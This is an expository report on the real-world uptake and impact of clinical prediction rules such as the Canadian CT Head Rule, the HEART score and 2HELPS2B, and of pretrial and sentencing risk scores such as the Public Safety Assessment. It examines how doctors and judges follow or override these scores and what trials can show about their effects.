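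The heart instrument's developers later built a revised version into the ECG machine, so clinicians didn't have to look anything up. *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) tested it on 10,689 patients at ten hospitals, with the probability either printed on the ECG or left off. The effect was clearest among unsupervised residents, who sent 56 per cent of patients home when the probability was printed and 45 per cent when it was not. They admitted 10 per cent to coronary care with it and 14 per cent without it. Among patients who had a heart attack or unstable angina, appropriate admissions stayed at 96 per cent.

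The benefits appeared in particular groups of doctors and hospitals, so they are less certain than the size of the trial suggests. They do fit the earlier results, because the least experienced doctors probably gain the most from a score, and the six Pittsburgh doctors who dismissed it included full-time emergency staff.

### What British GPs say they use

Some scores are far more popular than the heart instrument was. Plüddemann, Wallace and colleagues surveyed 401 British general practitioners (GPs) for *Clinical prediction rules in practice* (2014) and found that most knew and used rules for cardiovascular disease and depression. The GPs' most common reasons for using rules were to guide treatment and to meet local policy requirements. Ban, Perera and Stevens repeated the cardiovascular part of the survey with another 401 GPs in 2019 for *GPs' familiarity with and use of cardiovascular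 clinical prediction rules* (2020).

The headline figures from the later survey count GPs as users even if they use the rule "rarely". The table shows these figures alongside the share who use each rule in most or all relevant cases, and splits that share by whether GPs reported having the rule built into their practice's record software.

| Rule and what it estimates | Any use | Most or all cases | Most or all cases, rule in software | Most or all cases, other GPs |
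|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK: heart attack and stroke | 96% | 81% | 92% | 56% |
| CHADS scores: stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat | 97% | 85% | 93% | 67% |
| Wells score: clot in a deep vein | 93% | 70% | 90% | 53% |
| Wells score: clot in the lung | 82% | 48% | 73% | 33% |
| ABCD scores: stroke after a warning attack | 65% | 39% | 76% | 26% |
| Framingham scores: cardiovascular disease | 47% | 4% | 13% | 3% |

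GPs with a rule in their software report using it much more. This may be partly because GPs who use a rule often are more likely to know that their software contains it. Having a rule in the software is not enough to keep GPs using it either, as the Framingham scores show. British guidelines recommended QRISK, and between the two surveys use of Framingham fell by 39 percentage points while use of QRISK rose by 31.

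GPs' use of a rule does not seem to depend on whether they can easily work it out by hand. The CHADS and Wells scores are short sums of points, whereas QRISK is a long formula that needs a computer, yet GPs report using it about as much. When asked why they used cardiovascular risk rules, 91 per cent said to guide treatment and 63 per cent said to comply with guidelines or with the national scheme that pays practices for meeting targets. The questionnaire did not list understanding the calculation as a possible reason, so its results do not show how much that mattered.

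All these figures are self-reports from volunteers, who received a reward worth £5. Doctors may overstate how often they do what guidelines recommend, and neither survey checked the answers against patients' records.

### Barriers that come with being readable

The 2019 review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* groups the barriers to using these rules under knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. Doctors may not know that a rule exists, may be unable to choose among several for the same condition, or may forget to use one. They may believe that their own judgement is better, that a rule threatens their autonomy, or that patients will think less of them for using it. They may also lack the time, the data or the support of colleagues. The review doesn't estimate how common each barrier is, so a hospital would need to find out which ones its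 own staff face.

Several of the listed barriers arise because doctors can read the rule. They object that it omits an important factor, that its factors have no logical connection with the outcome, or that it oversimplifies the patient. The review also suggests that complex machine-learning models may meet resistance because they lack transparency. A readable model avoids that problem but gives doctors other reasons to reject it, and the net effect may depend on whether they agree with what they read.

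Clinicians' objections to a rule are not always a good guide to when to ignore it. The review cites a study by Reilly and colleagues of a rule for suspected cardiac ischemia. When doctors overruled the rule or did not consult it, more patients without the condition received unnecessary care than if the doctors had followed it every time. The review's recommendations include asking clinicians about a rule's logic and format, comparing the rule with their own judgement, and checking whether the factors they think it lacks would improve its predictions. In Pittsburgh, a check of that kind might have brought up bundle branch block before the worksheets reached the emergency department.

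### Reminders and compulsory scores

Researchers have tested ways to get clinicians to use five rules for deciding whether an injured patient needs an X-ray or a scan. A systematic search in March 2024 found 22 such studies, but only ten measured use of the rules, and most had no control group. The best comparison comes from a randomised trial of pop-up reminders about the Ottawa Ankle Rules, a short checklist for ankle injuries. Clinicians who saw the reminders used the rules for 93 per cent of patients, compared with 62 per cent for clinicians who did not, but the group that saw reminders also X-rayed more ankles.

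Studies without a control group mostly reported increases too. Use of a similar rule for knees rose from 36 to 61 per cent with reminder posters and teaching sessions. Teaching about the ankle rules raised their use after triage from 20 to 83 per cent, but their use before triage rose only from 3 to 7 per cent. Use of a neck-injury rule went from 85 to 80 per cent in one group of paediatric emergency doctors who received only written guidelines about it.

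Many such studies measure use from the patient's notes, for example by checking whether the doctor recorded the findings the rule uses. A reminder can improve the notes without changing how the doctor decides, and a doctor who knows the ankle rules by heart may apply them without writing anything down.

Electronic records give more reliable counts of use, which vary widely with how the hospital presents the tool. In *A Mixed-Method Case Study to Evaluate Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, 344 clinicians who treated cancer patients could type a shortcut to insert the patients' recent ratings of their own symptoms into a note. Between 2019 and 2023, 48 of them (14 per cent) did so. These ratings were not predictions, but the result shows that few people may use an optional tool even when it needs only a short command.

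Ten hospitals required doctors to complete a blood-clot risk model for every medical patient they admitted. *Use of a Risk Assessment Model for Venous Thromboembolism* found a calculated risk in the records of 90 per cent of 131,441 patients but not the rest, which suggests that some doctors had found a way around the requirement. The share of patients with a calculated risk ranged from 54 to 99 per cent between hospitals, and rose from 87 per cent in early 2021 to 98 per cent in early 2023. Of the 862 doctors with at least 25 patients, 72 per cent completed the model every time.

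Among patients with a calculated risk, doctors ordered preventive treatment for 96 per cent of those the model rated high-risk and 37 per cent of those it rated low-risk. The low-risk figure ranged from 21 to 77 per cent between hospitals. Some of the orders for low-risk patients may have been sound exceptions, and others may have come from doctors who filled in the form and then did what they had always done. A hospital can begin to tell these apart by comparing the time of the calculation with the time of the order, since a doctor who calculates the risk after ordering the treatment did not use it to decide.

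## Testing whether a score changes care

Even if every doctor in a hospital works out the A-B-C score, the score may not change any decisions or leave patients better off. Researchers can test for both effects with an impact study, which compares care with a clinical prediction rule to care without it.

Accuracy figures cannot replace a study of whether a score changes care, partly because doctors may already judge as well as the rule does. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 46 comparisons, and in 36 of them the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses. Such a rule may still spare patients a test, but only if doctors order fewer tests when they have it.

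### What reviews of impact studies found

*Impact analysis studies of clinical prediction rules relevant to primary care* (Wallace, Uijen and colleagues, 2016) covers 18 studies of 14 rules, and 13 of the studies were randomised trials. Ten of the 18 reported an improvement in their main outcome. The results varied with the kind of decision. In five of six studies of ankle, knee and neck injuries, the rule changed how doctors ordered imaging, and in both studies of chest pain it reduced inappropriate admissions. But three of the four studies that introduced cardiovascular risk scores found no effect on prescribing, referrals or patients' blood fats.

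One possible reason is that an injury rule specifies whether to order a particular X-ray, whereas a risk score gives a percentage and may not specify what to do next. Cardiovascular risk scores are among the rules British GPs say they use most, so high reported use is weak evidence that a score changes treatment.

In *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules*, Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017) included only randomised trials and found 27, covering 14 conditions. The table shows the conditions with at least three trials.

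| Suspected condition | Trials | Effect of adding a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial throat infection | 5 | 14% fewer antibiotic prescriptions (95% confidence interval 1% to 25% fewer) |
| Appendicitis | 5 | 32% fewer unnecessary operations (from 57% fewer to 8% more) |
| Heart attack or unstable angina | 3 | More early discharges, fewer admissions or fewer heart tests, depending on the trial |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 3 | Fewer antibiotic prescriptions, with no more bad outcomes |
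| Serious infection in feverish children | 3 | No improvement in care |

These are mostly effects on what doctors did. Only three of the 27 trials had patients' health as their main outcome. In one of them, British GPs used the FeverPAIN score to decide who should get antibiotics for a sore throat. Half of their patients had recovered within four days, compared with five days for patients whose GPs used delayed prescriptions.

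Sanders and colleagues rated 20 of the 27 trials as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least three of six respects. Doctors nearly always knew whether they were in the group with the rule, and a rule's developers often ran its trial. The chest-pain trials were the best conducted.

Weak designs are common outside such reviews. *Design, methods, and reporting of studies evaluating impact of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules* (2019) reviews 110 impact studies of prediction rules for heart and circulatory disease, of which only 35 were randomised. It classes 65 as unsuitable for measuring a rule's effect, including 40 that compared care before and after a rule's introduction with no control group.

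### One programme, two rules and opposite results

Two trials in the same 12 Canadian emergency departments show how much the result can depend on the decision a rule is meant to change. *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009) tested a rule for deciding which patients need neck imaging after an injury. *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2010) tested a rule for deciding who needs a CT scan after a minor head injury. The head rule recommends a scan if the patient has any of seven findings, such as signs of a skull fracture.

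The researchers matched the hospitals in pairs with similar imaging rates and randomly chose one of each pair for the programme. Doctors at the chosen hospitals agreed to follow the rule, attended an hour of teaching and received pocket cards and posters. To request imaging, they had to tick the rule's criteria on the form or give a reason for overriding the rule. The other six hospitals carried on as usual. The researchers compared a year before the programme with a year during it.

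| | Neck rule | Head rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,824 | 4,531 |
| Imaging rate, programme hospitals | 61.7% before, 53.3% after | 62.8% before, 76.2% after |
| Imaging rate, control hospitals | 52.8% before, 58.9% after | 67.5% before, 74.1% after |
| Forms completed by doctors | 1,672 of 1,950 (86%) | 909 of 1,166 (78%) |
| Patients for whom doctors read the rule correctly | 82.9% | 82.5% |
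| Imaging ordered although the rule was negative | 40 patients | 141 patients |
| Important injuries missed | None | None |

Neck imaging fell at all six programme hospitals and rose at all six control hospitals. The difference between the two changes was 14.5 percentage points. The researchers then withdrew the programme and kept collecting data for another year without telling the hospitals. The imaging rate stayed at 53.1 per cent at the programme hospitals and rose to 61.7 per cent at the control hospitals.

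The effect may be smaller than 14.5 points. The programme hospitals started with a higher imaging rate than the control hospitals and ended the programme only 5.6 points below them. The 14.5-point estimate depends on the assumption that imaging at the programme hospitals would otherwise have risen as it did at the control hospitals.

With the head rule, scanning rose in both groups, and the difference between the two increases was small enough to be due to chance. Stiell and colleagues say it is unclear why the results for the two rules differed, since the programmes were almost identical. Misunderstanding cannot explain the difference, because doctors read both rules correctly about equally often.

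A more likely reason is that there were few unnecessary head scans for the rule to prevent. Earlier research had suggested that hospitals could safely reduce head scanning to 62.4 per cent, and the programme hospitals were already at 62.8 per cent. For neck imaging, the suggested rate was 55.9 per cent, about six points below the hospitals' existing rate.

Doctors also overrode the head rule more often than the neck rule. They ordered 141 scans against the head rule, equal to 16 per cent of completed forms, compared with 2 per cent for the neck rule. If they had skipped all 141, the scanning rate would have been 67 per cent, still higher than at the start. The 257 requests without a completed form may include more overrides.

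In interviews afterwards, doctors said a CT scan had become the standard of care. Some thought a quick scan would get a patient out of a crowded department sooner than a careful examination would. Many felt they could easily bypass the rule without consequences.

The forms also show that doctors in both trials misread the short rule for about one patient in six, even with its criteria in front of them. A common mistake was to record that the injury had happened in a dangerous way when it did not meet the rule's definition of dangerous. Stiell and colleagues suggest that some doctors misread the neck rule because they wanted an image anyway. A visible rule can be easier to manipulate than a hidden one, because anyone who can see which box triggers a scan can tick it to get one.

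Doctors filled in a form only when they requested imaging, so the completion rates of 86 and 78 per cent do not measure uptake. Nobody knows whether doctors consulted the rule for patients they sent home without imaging. In the neck trial, completed forms cover a little under half of the eligible patients at the programme hospitals.

### A chest-pain score that doctors calculated but often overruled

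*Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2017) tested a score that doctors can add up at the bedside. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, the ECG, age, risk factors such as smoking, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors devised the score from clinical experience, without an algorithm. A total of 0 to 3 means discharge without further tests, 4 to 6 means admission for observation, and 7 to 10 means prompt invasive treatment.

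Nine Dutch hospitals took part in a stepped-wedge trial. All began with usual care, and every six weeks one more hospital, in random order, switched to the score, so each hospital served as its own comparison. But most patients treated with the score came late in the trial, so any trend over time could look like an effect of the score unless the analysis adjusted for it. Within six weeks, 18.9 per cent of the 1,821 patients in the score periods had a serious cardiac event, compared with 22.2 per cent of the 1,827 patients in the usual-care periods. These events included some narrowed arteries found on testing. After adjustment, the gap between the two groups shrank from 3.3 percentage points to 1.3.

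Poldervaart and colleagues had decided beforehand to call the score safe if they could rule out a 3-percentage-point increase in these events, and they ruled out any increase above 2.1 points. But the score did little to free up beds or staff. After adjustment, the share of patients discharged within four hours rose by 0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 5.6-point decrease to a 7.0-point increase.

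Doctors calculated the score for 97 per cent of patients, but they did not follow its advice for 291 of the 715 patients it rated low-risk, or 41 per cent. They kept most of these 291 patients for longer observation or admitted them, and repeated the troponin test for more than half. They also did not follow the advice for 22 of 190 high-risk patients.

The paper gives 18 per cent as the overall rate of departure from the advice, but its discussion mistakenly presents this as the rate for low-risk patients. The overall rate is low because it includes the 861 patients in the middle group, for whom the trial did not define any departure. Among the 905 patients for whom a departure was possible, the rate was 35 per cent.

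Doctors gave no reason for 55 per cent of the low-risk departures. They put 24 per cent down to intuition, 11 per cent to a more probable alternative diagnosis and 9 per cent to logistics.

Doctors may have used good judgement in some of these departures. They admitted 67 of the low-risk patients, and seven of them (10 per cent) turned out to have cardiac ischemia. Among all 715 low-risk patients, only 2 per cent had a serious cardiac event within six weeks. Doctors therefore seem to have picked out patients who were at higher risk than their scores implied. The comparison overstates their judgement somewhat, because hospitals find more heart disease in the patients they test more. The trial showed that the score was safe when doctors were free to overrule it, so a hospital that made the score binding could not rely on the same result.

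One low-risk patient died of an unknown cause four weeks after the visit. The doctor had calculated a score of 3, but the correct total was 4, because the patient was over 65 and had once had a stroke. A score of 4 would have led to advice to admit the patient for observation. It is impossible to know whether that would have prevented the death. The error was not corrected before the patient left, even though the score had only five parts, all of them visible.

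Because doctors can overrule a score, Sanders and colleagues recommend reporting two effects. The actual impact is what happens when doctors use their discretion, and the potential impact is what would have happened if they had followed every recommendation. In a Swiss trial of a score for feverish children, doctors prescribed antibiotics to about 42 per cent of children whether or not they had the score. If they had followed the score strictly, the figure would have been 31 per cent. In an American trial that combined the HEART score with repeated troponin tests, doctors ordered heart tests for 19 of 66 low-risk patients. None of the 19 had a serious event during follow-up. Without those tests, the share of patients discharged early would have been 53 per cent instead of 40.

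A large gap between actual and potential impact shows that doctors are rejecting the advice, but they may be right to. A hospital should check what happened to the patients in those cases before pressing its staff to comply.

### What a before-and-after study can establish

Many hospitals cannot run a randomised trial, so they compare the periods before and after they adopt a rule. *Impact of a Clinical Decision Rule on Hospital Triage of Patients* (Reilly, Evans and colleagues, 2002) reports such a comparison at a large public hospital in an American city. The rule used the ECG and three other predictors to sort patients with suspected cardiac ischemia into four levels of risk. The study compared 207 patients from March 1997 with 1,008 from August to November 1999, after the emergency department had adopted the rule as its standard of care.

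| | Before | After | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: patients without major complications whom doctors kept out of cardiac beds | 21% | 36% | 15 points (8 to 21) |
| Safety: patients with major complications whom doctors placed in cardiac beds | 89% | 94% | 5 points (−11 to 39) |

The rise in efficiency is too large to be chance, so doctors at this hospital were making different decisions in 1999 than in 1997. But the study cannot establish that the rule caused the change. The two groups were more than two years apart, and the hospital could have changed its staff, tests or supply of beds in the meantime. The evidence on safety is weaker still. Few patients had major complications, so the data are compatible with both a large improvement and a fall of 11 points.

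The Canadian trials show how far such a comparison can mislead. Without the control hospitals, the researchers would have concluded that the neck rule cut imaging by 8 points and that the head rule increased scanning by 13. But imaging also rose at the control hospitals, which suggests that the neck rule cut imaging by more than 8 points and that about half of the increase in head scans would have happened without the head rule. In Reilly's study, a control hospital would also have shown whether doctors throughout the city were sending fewer patients to cardiac beds by 1999.

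### A score built by an algorithm

2HELPS2B estimates a hospital patient's risk of seizures. Unlike the HEART score, it came from an algorithm, riskSLIM, which searches for the best small whole-number points for each risk factor. Many of these seizures have no outward signs, and doctors can detect them only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive and needs skilled staff, so hospitals want to know how long to keep each patient connected.

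| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Isolated discharges typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges that may be small seizures | 2 |

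A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated discharges scores 2 points. The predicted risk of a seizure is below 5 per cent at 0 points, 12 per cent at 1, 27 per cent at 2, 50 per cent at 3, 73 per cent at 4, and 88 per cent at 5 or more.

Researchers have tested the score's accuracy well. The algorithm learned the points from 5,427 recordings. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on 2,111 other patients at six centres. The AUC was 0.80, and predicted risks differed from actual ones by an average of about 4 percentage points. The team used these data to recommend at least 1 hour of recording for patients with 0 points, 12 hours for 1 point and 24 hours for 2 or more. The study used old records, so no doctor was acting on the score.

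The evidence on what happens when doctors act on the score comes from small before-and-after studies. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the introduction of the score at three hospital campuses in Texas. From January 2025, the specialists who read the EEGs added standard text to their reports giving the total score, the risk and the recommended recording length. The table shows the average hours of recording for patients who had no seizure.

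| Score | Before | After | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours (14 patients) | 16.4 hours (16 patients) | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours (22 patients) | 22 hours (47 patients) | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours (9 patients) | 26 hours (38 patients) | 24 hours |

Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5 per cent reduction in recording time, but they compare the highest monthly average before the change with the lowest one after it. Averaged over all the patients in the table, recording time fell by 15 per cent. However, more of the later patients had 1 or 2 points, and with the same mix of scores in both periods the fall is about 21 per cent. Patients with 0 points still stayed connected to the EEG for 15 hours longer than the score recommended. Some of the longest recordings were of patients in intensive care after a cardiac arrest, whose doctors may have wanted the EEG for other reasons.

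None of the 101 later patients in the table had a recorded seizure, which Valaparla and colleagues take as a sign of safety. They had excluded everyone who had a seizure during recording, though all the adults they excluded for this reason had scored above 2. The absence of seizures is still surprising, because at the risks Struck and colleagues predicted, about 16 of the 101 should have had one. The Texas patients may have been healthier, or their shorter recordings may have missed some seizures. The specialists may also have given higher scores to patients whose seizures they had already seen.

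For *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* (2022), Whalen, Aseem and colleagues had the EEG specialist and the intensive-care doctor at the University of North Carolina discuss the score every day. Recording time fell significantly for patients with 0 points, and doctors detected as many seizures as before in patients with 0 or 1 point. Detection fell markedly in high-risk patients, but there were too few to tell whether this was due to chance. A member of the team later told VJNeurology, a medical video channel, that overall detection had not changed significantly.

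There is good evidence that 2HELPS2B predicts seizures, and some evidence that recordings became shorter after hospitals introduced it. None of these studies was randomised, and none shows whether patients recover better or whether the score's readability helped. The specialist who reads the EEG can see why each point was given, but the doctor who decides when to stop recording often has little EEG training. In Texas, that doctor received a total, a percentage and a recommended number of hours, which a black-box model could also have supplied.

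### Why these trials cannot credit readability

A trial that compares a rule with usual care tests the rule together with everything introduced alongside it. In the Canadian hospitals, that included a departmental agreement, an hour of teaching and a compulsory form. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* therefore treats a rule as a complex intervention, whose effect depends on its accuracy, how clinicians interpret probabilities and whether they accept the advice.

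In the review by Sanders and colleagues, two trials of the same readable rules, the Ottawa Ankle Rules, show how much the workflow can matter. In French hospitals where doctors could use the rules as part of their own examination, they X-rayed 76 per cent of patients, compared with 99 per cent in control hospitals. In a Canadian department, staff applied the rules when patients arrived and sent those who met the criteria straight to X-ray. Neither the number of X-ray requests nor the time patients spent in the department changed.

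A structured form can affect care by itself. A British trial of a computer system for diagnosing appendicitis had two control groups. One received no help, and the other used only the structured form on which doctors recorded their findings. The rate of burst appendix with the computer was 0.47 times the rate with no help, but 0.81 times the rate with the form alone. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from making doctors record their findings systematically, although both estimates are too imprecise to establish any benefit.

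To isolate the effect of readability, a trial would have to give some clinicians a transparent model and others a black box, with the same training, display and workflow. The simplest way to do this is to use one model and hide its calculation from half the clinicians, as in the last two groups of the three-group experiment. The reviews by Wallace and by Sanders could not have included such a trial, because they accepted only comparisons with care that did not use the rule.

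Such a trial would need to be large, because the effect of showing the calculation is probably smaller than the effect of the advice itself. Suppose doctors order scans for 50 per cent of patients when they see only the output, and for 45 per cent when they also see the calculation. Detecting this difference would take about 1,560 patients per group, according to the formula for comparing two rates. If the researchers assign whole hospitals to each version, they must also correct for the correlation between decisions in the same hospital. Sanders and colleagues use a typical correlation of 0.063. With 200 patients per hospital, the correction multiplies the required number by 13.5, so each group needs about 21,100 patients from 106 hospitals. Matching hospitals and measuring their earlier scan rates, as in the Canadian trials, would reduce that number.

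A trial that assigned individual patients to the two versions would need far fewer people. But a doctor who has seen the calculation for one patient can remember it for the next, as the Michigan residents remembered the factors on their cards. The two groups would therefore become more alike as the trial went on. Assigning each doctor to one version is a workable compromise, as long as colleagues on the same ward don't show each other their screens.

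## Following and overriding risk scores in courts and child welfare

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a point score that courts in many parts of the United States use at bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a newly arrested person can go home before trial, and on what conditions. Unlike COMPAS, the PSA has a public formula. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets out its factors, their weights and the rules for converting points into scores. The PSA is a good case for studying what professionals do with a readable score, because judges are free to ignore it.

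### From nine factors to a recommendation

The PSA uses age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal record, but not race or sex. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the programme that supports the tool, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists which facts count towards each of the three scores.

| Predicted outcome | Facts that count | What the judge receives |
|---|---|---|
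| Missing a court hearing | Pending charge; any earlier conviction; missed hearing in the past two years; older missed hearing | Score from 1 to 6 |
| New arrest | Age; pending charge; earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions; missed hearing in the past two years; earlier sentence to incarceration | Score from 1 to 6 |
| New violent arrest | Violent current charge; violent current charge at age 20 or younger; pending charge; any earlier conviction; earlier violent conviction | A flag, or no flag |

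A computer adds up the points for each of the three outcomes and converts the totals. A pending charge counts towards all three totals, so a clerk who records one by mistake can distort them all.

Local officials in each court system draw up a table that matches combinations of scores to release conditions, based on their laws, their resources and the risk they will tolerate. New Jersey's table ranges from release on a promise to return to the most restrictive conditions, and its instructions recommend against release on a murder charge, whatever the scores. A judge who rejects a recommendation may therefore accept the scores but disagree with the local policy.

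APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids staff from calculating the scores by hand, because people make mistakes. It also requires every report to show the person's result on each of the nine factors, so a judge can check the inputs against the file but is not expected to calculate the scores.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on only in even-numbered cases (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers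 about the person's job, family or record.

Judges mainly chose between a signature bond (a signed promise to return) and cash bail, which the person must deposit before going home. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judges' choices with the PSA-based recommendations in 1,891 early cases. The county had worked out a recommendation for every case, even when the judge never saw it.

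| Recommendation and decision | Judge had no printout (943 cases) | Judge had the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail given | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Judges with the printout made the choice the PSA recommended in 76 per cent of cases, and judges without it did so in 70 per cent. The printout can therefore account for only 5.6 percentage points of the agreement (standard error 2.0).

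Judges with the printout rejected 162 of 335 recommendations for cash bail (48 per cent) but only 70 of 613 for a signature bond (11 per cent), so most of their overrides were lenient. The share of people who had to post cash bail was nearly the same in both groups, at 25.2 per cent without the printout and 25.6 per cent with it. The printout apparently made judges stricter with some people and more lenient with about as many others.

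The Associated Press (2019) reported one hearing at which the score seems to have made the difference. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an assault on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The court commissioner, who acts as the judge at these hearings, called it a close call and followed the PSA, which meant a signature bond.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

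To test whether the printout improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of wrong decision. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a new crime, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

Nobody can observe a false positive directly, because the person never received a signature bond. The decision determines which outcomes people can observe, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. The same problem makes it hard for judges to learn from experience. They may hear that someone they released robbed a shop, but they can't find out which of the people they jailed would have come back to court.

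Random assignment solves the problem for a comparison between the two groups. Let q be the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Since chance formed the groups, q should be the same in both. Each of these people received either a signature bond, which makes the case an observable true negative, or cash bail, which makes it a false positive. Therefore

false positives = q − true negatives

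and, when one group's figure is subtracted from the other's, q cancels:

change in false positives = true negatives without the printout − true negatives with it

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes, for example, 494 of 943 people (52.4 per cent) received a signature bond and committed no new crime without the printout, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1 per cent) with it. False positives thus fell by 0.7 points, although their rate is unknown in both groups. False negatives fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. In total, wrong decisions fell by just under 2 points, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way.

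Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for people's characteristics, and found no significant change in wrong decisions, whether judged by missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. The early data don't rule out a gain of a few points, but they give no reason to expect one.

Another approach is to assume that detained people, if released, would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. The assumption fails if the judge reacted to something outside the record, such as a lawyer's remark about a job. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, where judges make the first release decision from files alone. The researchers obtained the materials the judges had read, which makes the assumption easier to accept there than in Dane County.

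### How the score would have done alone

Judges in the trial were free to ignore the PSA, so it is harder to establish how well the PSA performs alone. When the judge and the PSA agreed, they were right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the difference between them. When the judge gave a signature bond against the PSA's recommendation, the outcome was recorded. But when the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail, no one knows what would have happened under the signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible outcomes for these cases, which gives a range for the difference in performance between the PSA and the judges.

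Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA's recommendation every time would have produced substantially more false positives than the judges did, and for violent crime it would also have produced more wrong decisions overall. Whether the judges did better overall depends on how bad each error is. For missed hearings, they were clearly better only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a missed hearing. For violent crime, they were clearly better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a violent crime. At the lower ratios tested, neither the judges nor the PSA was clearly better. Llama 3, a language model that received the same inputs, was also harsher than the judges.

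These results support the judges' leniency, though the county's table may be partly at fault. With a more lenient table, the same scores would have produced fewer recommendations for cash bail and so fewer false positives. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases with each recommendation and found no sign that seeing the PSA printout made judges better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

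The trial's final report, which Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, had similar findings. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the judge had the printout and 58 per cent when the judge did not. Yet 28 per cent of all people in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

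Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores separated people poorly, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, and that nearly everyone else would behave the same way whatever the judge decided. If so, even a perfect score that judges always followed could have prevented little crime.

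The county acted before these results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 2020 the court would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody.

### Scores that judges ignored or followed selectively

Judges in Pennsylvania made even less use of a risk score. Since July 2020, the state's courts have had a sentencing instrument that estimates the risk of a new conviction within three years of release from prison. It adds up points to give a score from 0 to 18. For example, someone under 21 gets 5 points for age, and someone over 49 gets none. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and eight other officials. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the instrument and called it "useless" and "a waste of time".

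The judges never saw the calculation, so they were not rejecting it. An early version of the tool displayed the score and how it compared with other people's. After public criticism, much of it about racial bias, the state's sentencing commission removed these details. The final version shows "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk people, and "NA" for those in between. "Additional Information" means that the judge should consider ordering a report on the person's background.

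Pruss attributes judges' disuse of the tool to the organisation around them. Counties already had customs about when to order background reports, the commission had removed most of the tool's content, and information about it was poorly communicated to judges. Even firm supporters of risk scores disliked this one. Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and Pruss thinks they probably knew more about such tools than most judges. The commission's early analysis also found no effect on sentences.

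The recommendation was more definite in Virginia, which introduced a risk instrument to identify low-risk offenders who could serve an alternative to prison. According to research that Pruss cites, judges still varied widely in whether and how they followed the recommendation.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia's judges often overrode the instrument. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that they did so in predictable ways. More lenient departures were associated with age, marital status and employment, while Black offenders received longer sentences than the instrument's advice implied. Pruss adds that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the instrument.

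Judges who override a risk score for young offenders may still accept its prediction. Youth raises the predicted risk of another crime, but a judge may impose a shorter sentence because a 19-year-old seems less blameworthy than a 40-year-old. The harsher treatment of Black offenders has no comparable defence, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that it may reflect bias. A court that only counted overrides would not distinguish between these two kinds.

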